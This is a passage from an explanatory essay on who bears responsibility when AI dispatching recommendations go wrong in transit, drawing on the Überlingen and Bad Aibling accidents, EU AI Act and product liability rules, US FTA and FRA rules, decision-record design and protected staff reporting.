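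The controller had been involved in an earlier incident in 2001, also while working alone. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens. That corrected his error of judgement, but the next controller working alone would still have no one to notice a different error. BFU described the link between the two events as a systemic weakness.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, received the widest criticism. Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted received suspended prison sentences, and one received a fine.

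No court ever judged the controller. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004. The two cases therefore don't prove that Swiss courts are more willing than German ones to hold managers responsible. The type of organisational fault probably matters too. A court can ask a manager why one person was working alone at a particular time, but it is much harder to convict anyone when several generations of managers failed to buy a lock over 32 years.

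In a 2006 civil case, a court in Konstanz held the German state liable to the Tupolev's airline, although the state had neither given an instruction that night nor staffed the control room. The court reasoned that Germany had let a foreign company control part of its airspace without a proper legal basis. Germany appealed, and the parties later settled.

### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

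In the Quarry Lane case, the vendor would be mainly responsible under Article 14 for the missing data age, and the agency would be responsible under Article 26 if a controller had too many calls to check anything. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or requires an agency to measure how many errors its staff catch. The Act also requires risk management and testing, so oversight is not the only safeguard, which partly answers Green's objection.

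These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Many dispatching tools may not fall under them. The Act's list includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic but does not mention rail. A safety component is, roughly, a part that protects people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The table gives an interpretation of the text that courts have not yet tested.

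| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for bus holds | Road traffic, but probably not a safety component | Probably not |
| Recommendations for bus short-turns | The same, but failure can leave people in danger | Uncertain |
| AI that controls traffic lights | Road traffic, and likely to be a safety component | Probably yes |
| Main-line train dispatching | Only under EU rail product law, if at all | Not directly, though future rail rules must take Article 14 into account |
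| Metro dispatching | Outside both the road traffic entry and that rail law | Probably not |
| AI that evaluates controllers or drivers | On the list under employment | Yes |

The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the even-headway rule is probably not AI under the Act. Two agencies could use identical approval screens and have different legal duties because only one agency's recommendations come from a learned model.

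The new Product Liability Directive may matter more to injured passengers. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A passenger can claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence, but she still has to prove the defect, the injury and that the defect caused the injury. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so.

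Two of the directive's rules matter for an approval gate. The manufacturer owes the passenger the full amount even if a third party, such as the controller, also made a mistake, and it can't use a contract to limit what it owes her. A continuous data feed can also count as part of the product. The directive gives the example of traffic data for a navigation system, so a supplier of late bus positions could be liable alongside the vendor. The directive covers the passenger's broken wrist but not the time that the other eight passengers lost. Software released before the deadline stays under the old rules, though a substantial later update might bring it under the new ones.

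### What US federal rules require

Neither of the two most relevant federal rules in the United States deals specifically with AI recommendations. The Federal Transit Administration's safety-plan rule (49 CFR Part 673) covers rail transit agencies and bus agencies that receive certain federal grants. Each must name an accountable executive, one person with ultimate responsibility for managing safety. Rail and larger bus agencies must also assess whether a change could create new hazards, and a new dispatching tool is an obvious candidate for that assessment. The rule doesn't specify what a controller must see before she approves an action.

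A 2024 Federal Railroad Administration rule (49 CFR Part 245) requires railroads to certify their dispatchers. It covers commuter and freight lines but not city metros that are separate from the national rail network. Railroads must train, test and monitor each dispatcher, and withdraw the certificate after certain violations.

The rule requires a certificate for the dispatcher but not for the software that advises her. This is the imbalance Elish describes, although the rule softens it. A railroad may not withdraw a certificate if an intervening cause prevented the dispatcher from complying or seriously impaired her ability to do so. It seems unsettled whether a wrong recommendation would count as such a cause. Injured passengers usually have to sue under state law, which often limits claims against public agencies.

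### What a decision record must hold

An ordinary log of the Quarry Lane case might record only that a controller approved a short-turn at 20:45:41 and that the trip ended at 20:46:30. Both entries are correct, but together they make her look careless. A record needs more detail than this to distinguish the responsibility of each of the five parties.

| What to store | In the short-turn case | What it helps to settle |
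|---|---|---|
| The data as the controller saw them | Bus shown before Mill Road | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Data age | Position from 20:41:10, received at 20:45:02 | Whether the fault began with the supplier or the software |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, age limit two minutes | Whether an update had changed the age check |
| Recommendation and alternatives | Short-turn, or continue to the terminal | Whether she had a safer option on screen |
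| Who decided and when | Controller 7, opened 20:45:20, approved 20:45:41 | Who had authority, and how long she looked |
| Reason | Next trip would start late | What she was trying to achieve |
| What was carried out | Doors opened at Quarry Lane, 20:46:30 | Where the action differed from the approval |

The system has to save the first item at the moment of the decision, because delayed position reports eventually reach the database. If investigators replay the evening from the database the next day, they will see the bus where it really was and could wrongly conclude that the controller had ignored a correct map.

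If two people have to accept an action, as in Deutsche Bahn's planned process, the record needs both decisions and what each person saw.

Without such a record, even a thorough investigation leaves gaps. At Bad Aibling, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung could establish only that the signal setter had cleared the train from Kolbermoor by 06:38:35. The investigators thought he had very likely done so soon after 06:29. The time of his first mistake, which set off all the others, is therefore uncertain by more than nine minutes.

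The AI Act's minimum storage period of six months is too short, because an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive. Storing the records for three years would cost little, since 200 recommendations a day at 50 kilobytes each add up to about 11 gigabytes over that time.

### Who may use the record against staff

The same record would let a manager rank controllers by speed, rejections or bad outcomes. Bad outcomes are a poor basis for discipline because they depend on workload. If one approval in 1,000 leads to a complaint, a controller who covers the evening peak and approves three times as many proposals as a colleague will receive three times as many complaints, even if both are equally careful.

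Discipline also changes how controllers use the approval step. A controller who accepts a bad proposal can blame the software, but if she rejects a good one, the mistake is hers alone. If managers search the logs for mistakes, her safest choice is to accept every proposal, and she will start entering stock reasons that nobody can object to.

The alternative is protected reporting, in which staff report their own mistakes and near misses and the employer promises not to punish them for what they report, with stated exceptions. US railroads can join a confidential scheme in which NASA receives the reports and removes the names. EU law has similar protections for aviation staff. The US transit safety-plan rule requires agencies to protect people who report safety concerns and to describe the behaviour that can still lead to discipline.

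Without such protection, a person who expects to lose his job over his answers has good reason to say less, and the agency can miss evidence that recordings don't capture. In the Überlingen investigation, recordings could establish what the controller said over the radio, but not what he knew about the telephones or the extra staff. He spoke to the investigators four times and answered all their questions, and BFU describes his statements as an essential basis for its analysis.

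Protection needs limits, or it will look to victims like a way for staff to escape any consequences. A single event can involve both a mistake and misconduct. At Bad Aibling, such a scheme should cover misreading a dark panel but not playing a game on duty. The promise of protection should therefore cover the report itself and leave the employer free to act on serious misconduct that it discovers in other ways. The promise also can't bind a prosecutor, who may be able to obtain the logs anyway, and staff should know this before they rely on it.

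Anonymous feedback protects people more completely but loses information. The feedback that Zieger and Richta describe for ADA-PMB is anonymous, so managers can't use it to discipline a train dispatcher, but also can't ask her what she meant.

A workable compromise is to control who sees the names. The safety team can see them, line managers see only totals, and a small panel that includes a staff representative must agree before anyone opens an individual's record for disciplinary purposes. The system should also log each time this happens. In Germany, an agency would often have to negotiate such terms anyway, because works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees. In the short-turn case, the agency's only advance warning came from two reports about late positions, and controllers are unlikely to send more such reports after seeing a colleague punished on the basis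 of her own.
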